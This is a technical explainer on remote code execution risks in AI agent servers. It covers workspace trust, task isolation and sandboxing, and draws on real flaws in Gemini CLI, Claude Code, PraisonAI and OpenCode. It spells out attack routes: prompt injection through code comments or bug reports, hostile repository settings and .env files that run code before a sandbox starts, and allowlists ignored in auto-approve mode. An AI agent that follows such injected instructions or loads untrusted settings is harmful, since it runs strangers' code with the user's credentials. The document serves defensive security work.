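# Workspace trust, task isolation and deny-by-default rules against remote code execution in agent servers

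## What an agent server is and how it can be made to run someone else's code

An agent server is a long-running program that accepts tasks from clients, over a network or a local port, and lets an AI model use tools to carry them out. These tools usually include reading files, editing them and running shell commands on the host, the machine where the server runs. Developers put an agent server behind a code editor, a web page or an automated build so that one coding agent can serve all of them. Some companies also use agent servers so their AI agents can hand work to each other. Google's Gemini CLI, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both come with an agent server.

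An agent server exists to run commands, so its developers have to make it safe by controlling who chooses the commands, not by forbidding them. Workspace trust is a recorded decision on whether a folder's own settings may take effect. Task isolation keeps one task's folder, settings, credentials and permissions from affecting another task. In a deny-by-default sandbox, the operating system refuses every request that a written list of rules does not allow. Many systems also require a person or a second program to approve individual operations before they run.

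### The path of one request

Suppose a programmer's editor sends an agent server a request to find out why a test fails in a code repository and fix it. The server must first accept or refuse the caller. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, call the part that does this the gateway. It may, for example, hold a list of permitted accounts or require new callers to complete a pairing procedure. The server then opens the workspace, the folder the task works on, and loads settings. These can come from the user's home folder or the workspace itself, and they affect which tools the model gets, which outside tool servers start and which standing instructions apply.

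The server then assembles a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex includes: the model's base instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask for permission, the user's standing instructions, the current folder, and finally the request itself. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command and return its output. The model only produces text; the program around it extracts the tool call, runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In the example, the model might issue calls to read the test file, run the test, change a line of source code in response to the error, and run the test again. This cycle, called the agent loop, ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. According to Bolin,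 a single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

An approval step can come between the model's proposal and its execution. According to its documentation, Gemini CLI requires the user to approve some tool calls but may run read-only operations without asking.

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, including Gemini CLI and Codex, and finds the same seven subsystems in each, though sometimes one is deliberately omitted. One of the seven, safety and permissions, varies widely. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent of about a hundred lines, limits cost and the number of steps. Codex has policy rules, a second model that reviews approval requests, and operating-system sandboxes on three platforms. Because the model only supplies text, the harness or the operating system beneath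 it must enforce any boundary meant to stop a bad proposal.

### Clients, tasks and contexts

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) supplies standard names for the parties to such a request. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation two months later, and version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a client as an application or agent that sends requests on behalf of a user or another system, and a server as an agent that exposes an endpoint and processes tasks. A task is the basic unit of work and has its own identifier and state. It moves from submitted to working and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, though it may pause along the way while the server waits for input or authorization.

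A context is an optional identifier that groups related tasks. In an example from MuleSoft, whose software brokers A2A requests, a first request receives task T1 and context C. A second request that includes C becomes task T2 and starts with the conversation from T1. A third that includes C becomes T3 and starts with the conversations from both. Some state therefore passes between tasks by design, and the server has to determine which tasks may share it.

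No field of an A2A task or message names the operation that the client wants, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, an article from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents. The server infers the operation from free text. A security check made when the request arrives can therefore establish who is calling but not which commands will run, because nobody has chosen them yet.

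An agent that one person runs in a terminal needs very little of this. The person has logged in to the computer and picked the folder, and is at the screen when the agent tries to run something. According to *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026), the terminal interface of Codex originally ran in the same process as the agent loop, and OpenAI then built a separate App Server for editors and other products. One App Server process hosts many conversations and starts a session for each. In the web version, work continues after the user closes the browser tab. When the agent needs permission, the server sends the client a request and pauses until it gets an answer.

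The server's code therefore has to handle explicitly what was implicit in a terminal session. The caller may be anyone who can reach the port, two tasks in one process may need different folders and settings, and the person who would have objected to a command may not be watching.

The risk also depends on how clients connect. Local programs that use the Codex App Server start it as a child process and communicate with it through its standard input and output, so another program cannot join in by connecting to a port. Gemini CLI's server can instead be reached at a web address. In a pull request (a proposed change to the code), shishu314 (2025) tested it by pointing Google's VS Code extension at such an address on the same machine. Anything else that can reach the address can also connect, unless the server requires credentials.

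### Remote code execution in a program that runs code

Remote code execution (RCE) in an agent server occurs when an unauthorized party remotely decides what code the machine runs. The definition depends on who made that decision because agent servers routinely run code, and the command that runs a test suite looks the same whether the user or an attacker wanted it. RCE is easy to recognize in most software. For example, if a web shop runs code that a visitor sent, something is broken.

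This is close to a much older idea of security. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* used the word for the means of controlling who can use or change a computer and the information it holds. It called an entity to which a system grants authorizations a principal, and separated authenticating (verifying who makes a request) from authorizing (granting access). An agent complicates this because the model, which has no account, picks the exact command. Pirch and colleagues address this by comparing the agent to an operating system. In their comparison, the model is the user, an untrusted actor, and the harness is the kernel, which has to check every request from the user's programs.

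The definition is unclear in some cases. Someone who asks an agent to repair a failing test has presumably agreed to run that test, but the test is code from the repository, and a stranger may have written it. Whether the stranger or the user "chose" that code depends on what the user knew about the repository, which is a good reason to ask whether the user trusts the folder before any task starts in it.

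An outsider can get to make the choice by three routes, and they call for different defenses.

A network client can send the server a task directly, and the defense against misuse is authentication. The 2025 text of A2A requires a server to authenticate every incoming request, but only against the requirements the server declares in its own agent card, a file describing its skills, address and login rules. A server that declares no requirements can therefore accept everyone. Ghumare advises developers to keep the card public, so that new clients can find the server, and to put authentication on the endpoint where tasks arrive. The JavaScript example in the same guide, however, starts its server with authentication switched off, which is normal for teaching code but becomes a risk if someone deploys it.

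Files in the workspace can also make the server run someone else's code. A repository can contain settings for the agent, and if the server applies them, whoever wrote the repository may be able to choose a program that the server starts, as in the Gemini CLI flaw of April 2026. This can happen even when the caller is legitimate, and without involving the model, since settings can take effect before the first prompt.

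The remaining route is the text that the model reads. In prompt injection, the model follows text in a web page, a code comment or the output of a command as if it were an instruction from its user. This works because the agent loop puts every tool result into the same prompt as the user's request. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose assistants in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with access to its user's files and accounts, and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context. They left out coding agents because those run under tighter control, so their findings about broken protections may not carry over to Gemini CLI or Codex. But the mixing does carry over, since Codex also adds the output of each command to the prompt for the next query, according to Bolin. Codex labels each instruction with a role that indicates how much weight the model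 should give it. This may help, but Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override any guidance that only the model enforces. Agent cards can also carry injected text, which is why Ghumare, in the second part of the guide, tells clients to treat a card as untrusted input.

Blocking one route to code execution leaves the others open. For example, a token stops strangers from sending tasks, but it doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a file comment that an authorized user's task reads.

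### An open endpoint and a calculator

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building agents, is a clear example of the network route. The project published an example A2A server, the subject of advisory GHSA-vg22-4gmj-prxw, that required no credentials and accepted connections from other machines. The server also gave its model a calculator tool that passed its input to Python's `eval`, which evaluates any Python expression, arithmetic or not. An outsider could therefore send a message in ordinary language, the model would pass an expression from it to the calculator, and the server would run that expression as code. The people who reported the flaw tested this with a real model, and the attack created a harmless marker file on the server.

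OSV's *CVE-2026-47391* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, classifies the case as both a missing authentication check and the evaluation of outside input as code. The open endpoint also let strangers cancel other people's tasks and read their task history. Version 4.6.40 contains the fix.

In the copy of the advisory that GitLab hosts, the reporters claim RCE only for A2A deployments that connect a public, unauthenticated endpoint to an unsafe tool. The project itself supplied that combination as an example to copy, and the framework let anyone in when the token was missing, so the case for calling this a configuration mistake is weaker than if a careless user had written the server. Requiring a token or limiting the calculator to arithmetic would have stopped strangers from running code, though with only the second change they could still have accessed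 the task histories.

Before version 1.0.216, the open-source coding agent OpenCode automatically started a web server that required no credentials. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026), any process on the machine could use it to run shell commands with the user's privileges. So could any website the user opened, because the server's settings allowed browsers to pass on requests from every site. Listening only on the local machine would have helped only partly, since both kinds of request come from the user's own machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-22812* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

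### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* contains eight design principles, and three of them bear directly on these cases. One is fail-safe defaults, which an encyclopedia entry on the paper summarizes as basing access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion", so a system refuses access unless someone has decided to allow it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. PraisonAI's framework had the opposite default, since leaving out the token allowed access.

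Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Agent servers tend to have several entry points, and developers can easily miss one. After the PraisonAI project had secured its other server paths, a further advisory at GitLab reported that one way of launching a team of agents still accepted tasks without authentication. There can also be gaps inside the system. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers Codex's own shell tool, while tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A user who has switched on "the sandbox" might well assume that it covers those tools too.

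The study notes *Protection of Information* summarize least privilege as giving a principal only the privileges it legitimately needs. PraisonAI's example calculator needed only arithmetic, but it could run any Python code with the rights of the server process. The principle is unusually hard to apply to agents. An engineer can list in advance the files a payroll program needs, but a free-text request to an agent comes with no such list. AGNTCY's article observes that A2A has no structured statement of a task's objective from which a server could work out which tools to permit. In practice, developers grant an agent more privileges than most tasks need and try to contain the excess in other ways.

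### Four questions before a command runs

Authentication identifies who sent the editor's request about the failing test, but the server's developers still need answers to four questions before the first command runs.

The settings that apply could be the user's, the server operator's or the repository's, and a stranger may have written the repository's settings.

An agent server process may serve several tasks at once, each with its own folder, credentials and permissions, so the server has to determine which task's state applies. Knowing a task's identifier should not be enough to access any of that state.

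Once the test suite starts, it is an ordinary program that can access whatever the operating system allows, and the prompt no longer restrains it.

An operation may have been approved by a person who read the command, allowed by a rule that somebody wrote months earlier, or run without anyone's agreement. A2A has a state in which a task pauses for authorization, but the working draft of the specification, as AGNTCY quotes it, forbids agents to treat the pause as permission. It also forbids them to assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or a protocol extension provides for it.

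## Workspace trust: deciding whether a folder's own settings may take effect

The repository with the failing test may also contain settings for the agent. The workspace trust decision covers these settings and any variables and tools the folder defines. It applies to the whole folder, and the program normally saves it so the user has to answer only once.

Workspace trust determines which configuration the agent works under, which can include whether there is a sandbox and which commands need approval. It is separate from both and comes before them: a sandbox limits what a running process can reach, and approval concerns one proposed command. A user can trust a folder and still refuse a command in it. An agent can also read and edit files in a folder the user doesn't trust, so withholding trust does not keep injected text in those files away from the model.

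### What a repository can bring with it

Most files in a repository do nothing until someone runs them, but an agent looks for its settings in known places and acts on them at startup. Google's documentation page *Trusted Folders* lists what Gemini CLI scans a new folder for: custom commands, skills (packaged instructions for a particular kind of job), settings that override the user's own, hooks, and tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Hooks intercept the agent's work at set points and can change its behavior. An MCP definition can name a program for the agent to start.

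Changing a value in an environment file, usually named `.env`, can change what runs. The agent adds the file's named values to its own environment and passes them on to the programs it starts. Programs often use these values to determine which server to contact or where to find additional code. A setting can also do damage without starting anything. Utevsky (2026) reports in *TrustFall*, an investigation of trust dialogs for the security firm Adversa AI, that a January 2026 flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let a project's settings redirect the agent's traffic to another server.

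If the user does not trust the folder, the agent runs in a restricted mode. Gemini CLI's "safe mode" ignores the project's settings file and `.env` files, connects to no MCP servers and loads no custom commands, not even the user's global ones. It also blocks changes to extensions and prompts before every tool call, even if the user has turned on automatic acceptance elsewhere. These prompts also give some protection against bad proposals from the model, provided a person is there to answer them. Codex restricts less. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, it skips the project's configuration, hooks and rules but still loads the user's and the system's configuration, including global hooks.

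### How three agents ask and what they remember

Code editors had this problem first, because opening a project could start programs named in its settings. Crosley, writing on a personal blog, traces the remedy to Workspace Trust, a feature Microsoft added to its Visual Studio Code editor in June 2021. Other editors work the same way. Zed initially restricts every folder because the folder's settings file may cause the editor to install and start MCP servers or language servers (background programs that analyze code).

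Workspace trust in Gemini CLI is off until the user enables it in their own settings. After that, the first time Gemini CLI runs in a new folder, it scans the folder and shows the results in a dialog, including warnings about settings that would approve tools automatically or disable the sandbox. The user can trust the folder, trust its parent and all of the parent's subfolders, or decline. Gemini CLI saves the choice in `trustedFolders.json` in the user's home folder. But if the agent is connected to an editor, the editor's trust setting takes priority over that file. Someone who trusted a folder in the editor just to work on the code may therefore have trusted it for the agent too.

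According to Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026), version 0.24.0 set default folder trust to "untrusted" in January. This seems to conflict with the documentation, which describes the folder trust feature as off by default. Both can be true if the January change applies to folders that nobody has yet marked as trusted or untrusted, on installations where the feature is on.

Claude Code shows its trust dialog when a user starts an interactive session in a folder they have not yet trusted, and Anthropic describes a separate approval prompt for MCP servers that the project defines. Trust granted in the user's home directory lasts only for that session, presumably because permanent trust there would cover nearly all of the user's files. For other folders, Claude Code saves the answer in a local file. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *claude-workspace-trust-fix* (2026), an audit of a third-party add-on,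 describes a script that edits this file to grant trust, to work around a bug that kept the dialog from appearing. The add-on passed the audit, but it shows that any program able to write to the file can grant trust on the user's behalf.

Codex loads a project's configuration only if the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. A trusted project's settings override the user's own wherever the two conflict. Even in a trusted project, however, Codex ignores project settings that would change the model provider, its web address or telemetry, and prints a warning, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. This exclusion covers the kind of redirection that affected Claude Code in January. The trust level also helps determine Codex's approval policy, according to Docs.rs' *Module config_types*, documentation generated from the Codex source code, so the decision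 to trust a project or not may also change how often the agent asks for approval before acting.

### Reading the folder before asking about it

A trust dialog protects only against what happens after the user answers it, and Claude Code has had several flaws that let a project's settings take effect without that answer. In October 2025 Anthropic fixed one in which a project's MCP servers started before the user had answered. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes two more, in which Git configuration or Claude settings inside a project could run code before the user clicked "trust". Version 2.0.71 fixed both. Another flaw, in March 2026, meant that a project's own settings could make Claude Code skip the dialog.

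Crosley says the flaw is that the program reads the repository to decide whether to trust it, and counts two such bypasses in 37 days. The fix is to settle the question of trust before anything in the folder can affect whether the question appears or how the program answers it. Gemini CLI also scans the folder before the user decides, which is safe as long as it only displays the results.

### The April 2026 flaw in Gemini CLI

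In headless mode nobody is present to answer a dialog, so the program has to assume an answer. A check fails open if it lets the request through when it cannot get an answer, and fails closed if it refuses. Gemini CLI failed open when it ran headless, because it treated the current folder as trusted and loaded the folder's configuration and variables.

Google disclosed this flaw on 24 April 2026 in an advisory that also covered a second one. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the advisory's text and severity score, 10.0 out of 10. The score describes an attack over the network that needs no account or user action and can do serious harm beyond the vulnerable program. The flaw had no number in CVE, the standard index of known vulnerabilities, when The Hacker News reported on it the following week. Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, a later database entry, lists it as CVE-2026-12537.

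The first half of the flaw is that folders are trusted automatically. According to the advisory, malicious environment variables in a folder's `.gemini/` directory could cause remote code execution.

The second half involved Gemini CLI's auto-approve mode, called "yolo", which runs operations without asking a person for consent. An operator could pair this mode with a tool allowlist, a list of permitted tools or commands, to limit an unattended agent to a few safe commands. But in auto-approve mode Gemini CLI ignored the finer-grained entries on the list, so an operator who had allowed the shell tool only for `echo`, which prints text, had in practice allowed every shell command. An attacker could exploit this through prompt injection, for example in a bug report that the agent was sorting. The flaw most affected operators who had followed Google's advice to use a strict allowlist for this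 kind of job.

Both problems occurred only in headless use, but they affected every workflow that ran Gemini CLI through Google's GitHub Action, a packaged step for automated jobs on GitHub. Google credited Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security with reporting them.

| Component | Affected versions | Repaired in |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, stable | all before 0.39.1 | 0.39.1 |
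| Gemini CLI, preview | 0.40.0-preview.2 | 0.40.0-preview.3 |
| `run-gemini-cli` GitHub Action | all before 0.1.22 | 0.1.22 |

Since the fix, headless mode requires explicit trust before it processes a folder's configuration, and auto-approve mode applies the allowlist. The Action downloads the newest Gemini CLI unless a workflow pins a version, so most workflows received the fix automatically. Operators who had pinned a version had to upgrade themselves. Google warned that jobs could break in both cases, because some depended on the old behavior and could now fail without an obvious error.

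### A warning ten weeks earlier

Automatic trust in headless mode was a deliberate convenience. In February 2026 a Google developer extended it in the pull request *fix(core): improve headless mode detection for flags and query args* (galz10, 2026). Commands that included their prompt on the command line were still causing folder-trust errors, so the change made such runs count as headless and therefore trusted. It treated runs with the auto-approve flag the same way. Google's automated reviewer suggested only removing some duplicated code, and the project merged the change on 12 February.

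An automated account, gemini-cli-robot (2026), then submitted a copy of the same change for a preview release in *fix(patch): cherry-pick 08e8eea*. This time the automated reviewer flagged it as a critical security bypass, because a typed question or the auto-approve flag now made any folder trusted. It listed untrusted hooks and unsanitized environment variables among the consequences. A maintainer merged the copy the same day. On 13 February another developer stopped the auto-approve flag from counting as a sign of headless mode and described this as fixing a regression.

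The reviewer's proposed fix would not have prevented the April flaw. It was to rely only on verified signs of an automated environment, such as the variable that build systems set to identify themselves. Gemini CLI would still have trusted every folder in an automated build, which is where Google's advisory located the danger. The reviewer was right that headless mode and trust should not be linked so loosely, but under a stricter test for headless mode, Gemini CLI would still have trusted folders because it was running in that mode.

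In 2026, Claude Code also still skipped trust verification in non-interactive runs, according to Anthropic's documentation. One version of the documentation makes an exception for the `--worktree` option, which still requires the user to have accepted trust for the directory. Utevsky found that a project's MCP server started without anyone's consent in an automated job, because Anthropic's official GitHub Action enables such servers automatically. Google gave its own tool's headless behavior the highest possible severity rating, while Anthropic leaves it to operators to run only folders they trust.

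### Why a later sandbox could not help

Novee Security reported that the April flaw let commands run directly on the host before the sandbox had started, so the sandboxes in which many operators of build jobs run agents would not have contained it. SecurityWeek's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* gives the same account.

The reason is that the agent reads its settings before it confines itself or the commands it runs. It starts as an ordinary process with the rights of whoever launched it, and it reads the settings partly to find out whether to use a sandbox and which one. If a setting starts a program during this phase, that program has the full rights of the original process and keeps them even if the agent later creates a sandbox for other processes. A hostile settings file could also turn the sandbox off, which is why Gemini CLI's dialog flags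 that setting.

An operator can start the whole agent inside a container or virtual machine, so that it is confined before it reads anything. Alternatively, the agent can first read only the user's settings, then read the folder's settings after it receives a decision on whether to trust the folder.

galz10, who developed the February change, proposed a more limited way to combine trust with a sandbox. When a sandbox is on, Gemini CLI could read four sign-in variables from an untrusted folder's `.env` file, because sign-in otherwise failed there, and still block everything else. This leaves a small risk, because a key supplied by a stranger would connect the session to the stranger's account.

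### One pull request, before and after the repair

Suppose an open-source project has a build job in which Gemini CLI reviews every pull request. When an outsider opens one, the job copies their branch onto a runner, the temporary machine that runs the job. The job then starts Gemini CLI in headless mode, with auto-approval on and an allowlist of a few harmless commands.

Before the repair, Gemini CLI would have trusted the copied folder and loaded the variables in it. Harmful values could have caused code to run on the runner, with access to any credentials the job held, before the model read any of the proposed change. An outsider could instead have put instructions in a code comment. If these led the model to propose a command that was not on the allowlist, Gemini CLI would have run it anyway.

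With version 0.39.1, the outsider's variables and settings have no effect unless the operator declares the folder trusted. The model still reads the comment and may follow it, but Gemini CLI refuses commands outside the allowlist. The outsider can try to make the model misuse an allowed command or write a favorable review of bad code.

The repair can also disable the project's own review settings, which may be in the same `.gemini/` directory. Gemini CLI cannot distinguish the files the project wrote from those the outsider added or changed in the branch, so it ignores everything in that directory when the folder is untrusted.

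### Declaring an untrusted folder trusted

Google left the decision to operators, who can set the variable `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` to "true". According to the advisory, operators should set it if their job handles trusted inputs, such as pull requests from known collaborators. If the job handles untrusted inputs, they should follow Google's guidance on hardening the workflow before setting it.

So the second operator also ends up declaring the folder trusted, although nobody believes that its contents are safe. The first operator sets the variable based on a judgment about the people who wrote the files, but the second can only be claiming that hostile settings won't reach the folder or won't do much harm if they do. That claim can be reasonable, for example if the job checks out the project's own branch and gives the agent the outsider's changes as text to read, because the settings in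 the folder are then the project's. It would also help to follow Utevsky's advice for Claude Code, which is to run the agent only on reviewed and merged code, keep production credentials off the runner, and require a person to inspect any pull request that changes the tool-server definitions.

Gemini CLI cannot check any of this, because it receives only the word "true". An operator who sets the variable just to get a broken job working again undoes the first half of the fix for that job. This is a likely mistake, because the update broke jobs and setting the variable is the quickest way to restore them.

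Google did not tell the second operator to leave the folder untrusted and let the agent work in safe mode. Safe mode prompts before every tool call, which cannot work when nobody is there to answer. According to the current documentation, a headless run in an untrusted folder stops with an error if the folder-trust feature is on. The operator can then abandon the job or override the check. A headless safe mode that kept the user's own settings and allowlist but ignored the folder's would suit the outsider's pull request better than either option.

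The variable is named `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the documentation but has a different name in the advisory. According to the documentation, there is also a command-line flag, `--skip-trust`, and both overrides apply only to the current session. If a version of the program does not recognize the variable name an operator has used, the folder should stay untrusted, so the job will probably fail rather than run with the folder trusted.

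### How the decision reaches the agent server

An agent server, like the build job, cannot count on a person to answer a trust dialog. Its configuration or the client has to supply the answer, and the server's code has to pass that answer to every part that loads something from the folder. Gemini CLI took more than a year to put this in place.

The server originally used a fixed value of "true" in one of the function calls that should have depended on folder trust. In September 2025, shishu314 replaced it with the user's actual setting, and Google merged the change on 11 September. The automated reviewer pointed out that the first version read the setting from a text file without checking its type. If someone had written "false" in quotation marks, the program would have treated it as true, because JavaScript, the server's language, counts any non-empty text as true in a condition. The reviewer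 recommended accepting only the exact logical value true, so that any malformed setting would count as false. GitHub marks the comments as outdated, which means the lines in question changed afterwards.

Settings can contain placeholders that name environment variables, and the program replaces each placeholder with the variable's value. A stranger's settings file could use one to copy a secret, such as an API key, into a setting that the agent later sends elsewhere. As part of a larger change proposed in March 2026, *feat(a2a): propagate agent settings to experimental A2A server* (alisa-alisa, 2026) had the server load a folder's settings with the placeholders untouched and fill them in only if the user trusted the folder. It also turned off the discovery of remote agents by default, after a reviewer objected to the opposite default. The design is sensible, but the project closed the pull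 request without merging it, so it is no evidence that a release contained these protections.

According to the release notes, version 0.41.0 brought the April fix for headless mode into that release line in May 2026. In July, version 0.53.0 enforced workspace trust and task isolation in the agent server itself. The server had begun receiving the trust setting ten months earlier, but that was evidently not enough.

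Around the start of September, Gemini CLI 0.59.0 made workspace trust fail closed and filtered out MCP servers in restricted mode, according to Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The documentation had already said that untrusted folders would get no MCP servers, so a fix to "enforce" this suggests that they sometimes did. Version 0.60.0 began to sanitize extension-supplied environment variables that can alter how a program runs, and to check who owns the system-wide configuration files. Ownership matters because these files override or supplement the user's settings, so they are a poor basis for trust if anyone on the machine can rewrite them.

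According to Google's *Latest stable release* (2026), Gemini CLI 0.64.0, released on 13 October 2026, passes on the resolved trust state in headless mode, meaning that the program works out once whether a folder is trusted and gives the result to its other parts. The one-line note does not describe what went wrong before. If each part works out trust separately, one can treat a folder as trusted while another does not, and the April repair would then depend on every part getting it right. By this time Gemini CLI had fewer users, because Google had moved unpaid users to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June.

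### A single answer for a changing folder

All this work makes sure that the program respects the user's answer. It does not make the answer a good one.

Gemini CLI records trust for a location on disk, so the decision still applies after the contents change. A developer may trust a repository after reading its settings, then download a colleague's update that adds a new MCP server, which the earlier decision also covers. Trusting a parent folder also covers repositories that the user has not yet downloaded. An agent could instead ask again whenever the relevant files change. Since version 0.60.0, Gemini CLI has done something similar for extensions, prompting for consent when an extension's environment changes.

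Repeated questions are also a problem because people stop reading them. In *TrustFall*, Utevsky compared four command-line agents in May 2026 and found that all of them preselected "yes", so pressing Enter once was enough to start a project's MCP servers. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name. Cursor's agent warned about MCP servers without listing them, while Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI only asked in general terms about trusting the folder. Utevsky writes that developers click through such prompts dozens of times a week. This is plausible, but *TrustFall* doesn't measure it or test whether Gemini CLI's list leads people to refuse more often.

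Before version 2.1, Claude Code's trust dialog warned that a project's MCP definitions could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with those servers disabled. The newer dialog has no such option. Anthropic describes a separate approval prompt for the servers, but Utevsky found that settings inside the repository could approve them in advance.

Anthropic reviewed the report and declined to treat this as a vulnerability. In its view, a user who accepts the dialog consents to the project's whole configuration, so whatever runs afterwards has the user's permission. This view has some merit because someone who trusts a repository will probably run its tests and build scripts anyway, and those can do as much damage as an MCP server. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the line there, but objects that the dialog does not tell users what they are agreeing to. A person may be willing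 to run a project's tests after looking at them, without expecting an unconfined program to start as soon as they press Enter.

Utevsky proposes that agents accept the most powerful settings only from places outside the repository, such as the user's own configuration or an administrator's. Codex already does this for some settings, which it ignores in a project's own configuration even when the project is trusted. This reduces the harm from trusting a folder by mistake, but teams can no longer share those settings through the repository.

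Even a careful trust decision covers only the configuration that the agent recognizes. Other programs, such as the version-control program Git, also keep settings in repositories. In versions of Cursor before 2.5, the agent could trigger a Git hook that ran a stranger's code when it carried out a routine Git operation in a repository hidden inside the project. The Hacker News quotes the researcher Assaf Levkovich, who attributes the flaw to the way Git's features interact, not to Cursor's core logic.

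## Task isolation: keeping one task's folder, settings and permissions out of another

A trust decision applies to one folder, but an agent server may have several folders open in one process. Task isolation keeps the tasks in those folders from affecting one another, and it matters even when every client is honest. For example, a developer may have the server repair their own project in one editor window while it reviews a stranger's repository in another. The two tasks should not have the same permissions, even though the same person owns both.

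Tasks in the same A2A context share a conversation by design. The problem is unintended sharing, which is likely when developers put code written for the terminal behind a server, because every task then shares state that used to belong to one person's session.

### What tasks in one process can share

The operating system gives each process one current folder and looks up relative paths from there. If a server changes that folder for one task, it changes for every task in the same process. CLI Agent Spec, a set of design rules for command-line tools that agents use, warns that a tool may then load a different configuration, or work on the wrong project's files without reporting an error. It recommends that tools use absolute paths and never change the calling process's folder.

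A server can also cause problems by never changing the folder. In April 2026, a user reported on OpenAI's forum (*Codex CLI --cd ignored when connecting to Codex app server*) that every session used the folder where they had started the server, even when they named another one. The user only wanted sessions to open in the right place, but a session in the wrong folder may also get that folder's settings and trust decision.

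Environment variables belong to the whole process too. Under Gemini CLI's conventions, developers should not change them directly in tests, because one test's change can leak into the next. Several test files for the agent server did so anyway, according to a February issue listed by Good First Issue (2026), and Google corrected them in version 0.57.0. The issue concerned only tests, but changes can leak between two tasks in one server process in the same way.

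OffSeq's *CVE-2026-13745* (2026) describes a flaw in which an untrusted `.env` file could override the variable `GEMINI_CLI_HOME` and cause code to run. The variable's name suggests that it sets where Gemini CLI looks for the user's files. If so, an untrusted folder could supply settings that the program would treat as the user's. The record appeared in September 2026 but links to the April advisory on headless mode, so this is not the flaw that Google fixed in the agent server in July. Still, if a server copied one folder's `.env` values into its own environment, every task in that process would receive them.

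An agent server combines the user's settings with the folder's, and it has to do this afresh for each task. In June 2026 the developer AriaZhao-coder proposed a fix for the way Gemini CLI's agent server combined them. If a folder set even one value in a section of the settings, the folder's section replaced the user's whole section, so an unrelated value could remove one of the user's restrictions. If a server also kept the combined settings for the next task, that task would lose the restriction too.

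The trust decision and the approval mode are usually single values, so one mistaken read is enough to give a task the wrong permissions. Remembered approvals are harder to handle. Gemini CLI has let users save "always allow" answers since version 0.20.0, and in version 0.38.0 Google made saved approvals depend on context. The same command can run different code in different folders, so a developer who always allows the test command in their own project has not agreed to run a stranger's tests.

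Credentials tend to outlast the tasks they were granted for. AGNTCY observes that the usual process of granting an access token does not tie the token's authority to a task's objective or lifecycle. A server that obtains a broad token for one task may therefore still hold it when the next task starts, even though that task may not need it.

When a client cancels a task, the server has to stop that task's agent loop without stopping any other, and then clear the cancellation signal. The signal can fail to arrive, or remain after the task has stopped. According to Releasebot, Google made two related fixes to its agent server in the summer of 2026. One made sure that canceling a task stopped its execution loop, and the other cleared an old cancellation error when a new message arrived. The first matters for safety because a person who cancels a task after seeing a bad command expects no more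 commands to run.

Tasks can also collide through the names a program stores them under. In the part of Gemini CLI that code editors connect to, version 0.63.0 fixed a bug that could give files the same name within the same minute. Version 0.64.0 made that part look up a session by its exact identifier. A looser match could have selected the wrong session.

### Two tasks and one variable

Suppose an agent server keeps its working state in one process-wide variable, `current`, with three fields: the folder, whether the user trusts it, and whether operations run without approval.

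A developer starts task A in their own project, `payroll`. They trust the project and turn on auto-approve mode, so the server sets the three fields to `payroll`, "trusted" and "auto-approve". The model proposes running the test suite, which takes several minutes, and the server handles other requests while it waits.

The developer then starts task B to summarize `contrib`, a stranger's repository that they have not marked as trusted. The code that opens B sets the folder field to `contrib` and leaves the other two fields unchanged. This was harmless in the terminal version because nobody changed folders during a session.

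Before loading the settings in `contrib`, the server checks `current`, finds "trusted" and loads them. If the settings define an MCP server, the stranger's program starts. Later the model proposes a shell command, perhaps because of an instruction hidden in a code comment. The server checks `current` again, finds "auto-approve" and runs the command. The stranger now has remote code execution, although the developer never trusted `contrib` and turned on auto-approve mode only for `payroll`.

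Task A also goes wrong. When its tests finish, the model tries to edit a file by its relative path, and the server looks for that file in `contrib`.

Having each task write all three fields whenever it resumes work does not fully isolate the tasks. Task B starts as untrusted, with approval required, but when task A's tests finish, A writes its own values back. If B is halfway through a step, its next check uses A's permissions. This is a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which the tasks write and check the fields, and a test that runs one task at a time will never reveal it.

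The better fix is to give each task its own configuration object, which the server passes to every function that acts for that task. When B's code checks for trust, it reads "untrusted" from B's object and skips the settings in `contrib`. When the model proposes a command in task B, B's object requires approval, so the server pauses the task and requests approval from the client. Task A continues in `payroll` with auto-approve on. Neither task writes to the other's object, so the order of events no longer matters.

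This works only if the objects share no nested data. If both refer to the same list of remembered approvals, an approval given in A still takes effect in B. Copying an object can also lose values. Gemini CLI 0.61.0 included a fix to preserve the properties of the agent loop's context object when code copied it, though Google's one-line note does not identify the properties. A check that finds no approval mode should require approval, so that losing the value in a copy does not remove the protection.

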